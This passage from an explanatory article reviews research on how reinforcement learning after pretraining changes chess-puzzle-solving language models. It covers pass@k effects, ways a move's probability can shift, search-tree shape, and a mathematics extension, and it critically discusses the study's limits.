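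The advice depends on whether the goal is a higher pass@1 or a higher pass@16. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 in every part of the experiment. It raised pass@16 sharply and then slowly for the 20-million-parameter model, but for the larger models pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. More pretraining raised both measures. Before reinforcement learning, the 200-million-parameter model scored 29.5% at pass@1 and 73.3% at pass@16 with 4 billion tokens of pretraining, and 36.5% and 81.0% with 53 billion. The nearly flat pass@16 results agree with what Yue and colleagues found on ordinary benchmarks, and their cause can be examined more closely in chess.

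### Three ways a move's probability can change

Shen and colleagues first tested whether training merely sharpened the starting model. Sharpening would raise every move's probability to the same power α and rescale the results to add up to 1. With α = 2, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 78%, 20% and 2%. The most likely move becomes more likely, but the order of the moves never changes.

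For the 50-million-parameter model pretrained on 4.6 billion tokens, the best-fitting single α rose from 1.05 after 50 steps to 1.35 after 750, so the model sharpened on average. But this value accounted for only 17% of the difference between the starting and trained models' move probabilities. The best α also varied widely between positions, with the middle half of values ranging from 1.14 to 2.81.

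They then sorted the changes by the rank of the correct move. These are the main categories:

- Amplification of a correct move: the move was among the model's top three before training, is still there, and has gained probability.
- Tail discovery: the correct move had a probability below 5% and was outside the top three, and training moved it into the top three.
- Wrong-mode amplification: the correct move stays outside the top three, while the wrong move that the model liked best at the start gains probability and stays in the top three.

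Other categories cover correct moves that rose from a probability of 5% or more, and correct moves that dropped out of the top three.

Amplification was the main pattern on the easiest puzzles. Tail discovery and wrong-mode amplification became more common as difficulty rose. On one puzzle from the hardest tier, the pretrained model gave a wrong move about 95% probability. The supervised stage spread the probability over many moves but left very little on the correct one, a queen move to e3. Over 750 steps of reinforcement learning, the correct move became the most likely, though a wrong queen move to b4 kept a substantial share.

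GRPO never rewards a wrong move directly, so training on other puzzles most likely strengthened the wrong moves. These positions all come from the test set, and the model never trained on them. If a forcing capture wins most easy puzzles, training makes such captures more likely everywhere, including in hard positions where a quiet move wins. On hard puzzles, all eight attempts in a training group often fail, which leaves GRPO no signal to correct this habit.

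### How discovery can leave pass@16 flat

An invented set of 100 one-move puzzles shows how the three changes can cancel. Another 22 puzzles, not in the table, do not change.

| Change | Puzzles | Correct move's probability | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct move amplified | 60 | 40% → 70% | 99.97% → 100% |
| Correct move promoted from the tail | 8 | 3% → 25% | 39% → 99% |
| Wrong move strengthened | 10 | 6% → 1% | 63% → 15% |

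Pass@1 rises by about 19 points, nearly all of it from the amplified moves. These add almost nothing to pass@16, because when each attempt has a 40% chance of success, at least one of 16 already succeeds almost every time. At pass@16, the 8 promoted moves gain the equivalent of 4.8 solved puzzles and the 10 spoiled moves lose 4.8, so a flat average can hide both new successes and new failures.

Shen and colleagues explain their flat pass@16 this way, which is plausible, but the categories do not establish it. Wrong-mode amplification requires only that the wrong move gain probability. If it gained only from other wrong moves, pass@16 would not change. The categories also describe single positions, whereas real puzzles require several correct moves in a row.

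"Tail discovery" is also a generous name. A move with a probability of 4% turns up in 16 attempts about half the time and in 128 attempts almost always, so finding it more often counts as sharpening under a pass@k test. The definition also sets no minimum gain, so a correct move could reach third place with less probability than it had before if a wrong move takes nearly all the probability. The promotions do rule out pure power sharpening, which cannot change the order of moves. Anyone could apply a stricter threshold, such as 0.1%, using the checkpoints in Pre2Post-Chess-RL, which are provided for the analysed model every 100 steps. The release has gaps among the larger models, where pass@16 was flattest.

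Some of the gain at pass@1 may also come from reinforcement learning overcoming handicaps left by the supervised stage, without teaching any new chess. In tests by Shen and colleagues, models that learned to write searches did worse at pass@1 than models fine-tuned on the solution moves alone. The answer's moves made up a small part of the search models' training text. These models also had to predict the opponent's replies, and a puzzle's own replies are not always the best ones, so a model could follow a sound line that differed from the puzzle's. Substituting the puzzle's replies during the search improved pass@1.

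### Wider searches, not deeper ones

Because the reasoning consists only of moves, a program can rebuild the search tree from each answer. Shen and colleagues did this for models with 20 and 50 million parameters. During reinforcement learning, the trees branched more and grew wider relative to their depth, while their maximum depth stayed about the same or fell slightly.

The searches did improve. Stockfish ranked the candidate moves higher, with larger gains for the model's own moves than for the replies it expected from its opponent. The correct first move appeared in the search trees more often, and the model more often chose the best candidate it had considered. The model also followed the strict branch-by-branch order of the supervised examples less closely and returned to earlier lines more often.

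The measure of depth was whether a tree contained the first one, two, three or four moves of the solution. Training improved all four figures, but the gains shrank quickly with depth. After 1,000 steps, few of the larger model's answers contained all four moves.

Shen and colleagues conclude that training improves the choice of candidates faster than it improves long searches, and suggest using supervised examples with deeper lines. The reward may have contributed to this gap. The model sees each real reply before its next move, so it can solve a long puzzle without searching the whole line, by finding a good first move and then playing well from each new position. Most training puzzles were also easy, and a deeper search would seldom have changed the result on those.

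A correct move does not prove that the model used its search. Dionisopoulos and colleagues found that fine-tuning on best moves alone produced the strongest play after reinforcement learning, but the model's written reasoning often contradicted the move it chose. Fine-tuning on sequences of several moves gave comparable play, reasoning that matched the move, and steadier training.

### The same pattern in mathematics

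To see whether the formula extends to ordinary text, Shen and colleagues pretrained a language model with about a billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from a collection of mathematical web pages. They saved 14 checkpoints, starting at 10 billion tokens. They gave each one the same supervised training on worked solutions, then up to 3,000 steps of GRPO on school and competition problems. Checkpoints with a lower pretraining loss again reached higher scores, and the gain per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning rose almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens.

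This is weaker evidence than the chess results. All 14 checkpoints come from one training run of one model size, so the test can't show the effect of model size. Loss falls and mathematical skill rises during the run, so the two should rank the checkpoints in nearly the same order anyway. Mathematical web pages may also contain the test problems or similar ones, and later checkpoints have trained on more pages, so they are more likely to have seen them. The chess experiment ruled out this kind of exposure by deleting games.

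### What the experiment leaves open

Every model was pretrained on human games, so the formula describes how much that experience helps, not whether it is necessary. Shen and colleagues built their collection so that they could select games by player strength, but the formula is based on differences in the number of games and model size. A model trained only on beginners' games might predict those games very well and still solve few puzzles, in which case its loss would not predict its later score. Training on random legal games would be closer to the setting of the invented puzzles used elsewhere in this field, because the models would have learned the rules without seeing deliberate tactics.

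The runs were also too short to show whether the weakest models would eventually improve. These models gained little within a few thousand steps, which could mean either that they had reached a permanent limit or that they needed more training. A straight line fitted to the flat stretch before a delayed jump would not predict the jump.

Two features of the set-up limit how far the formula's numbers can be relied on. First, the models had an error in how they handled text longer than their pretraining games. A corrected version of the supervised stage showed that this error hurt the small models most, so it may have exaggerated the effect of model size. Second, loss falls much faster with additional data for chess than for language. In the fitted formula for pretraining loss, the part that depends on data is proportional to the number of tokens to the power −0.68, compared with about −0.28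 for language. Applying the 20–28% share for reinforcement learning to language models would therefore assume that extra pretraining helps as much with text as with chess games.
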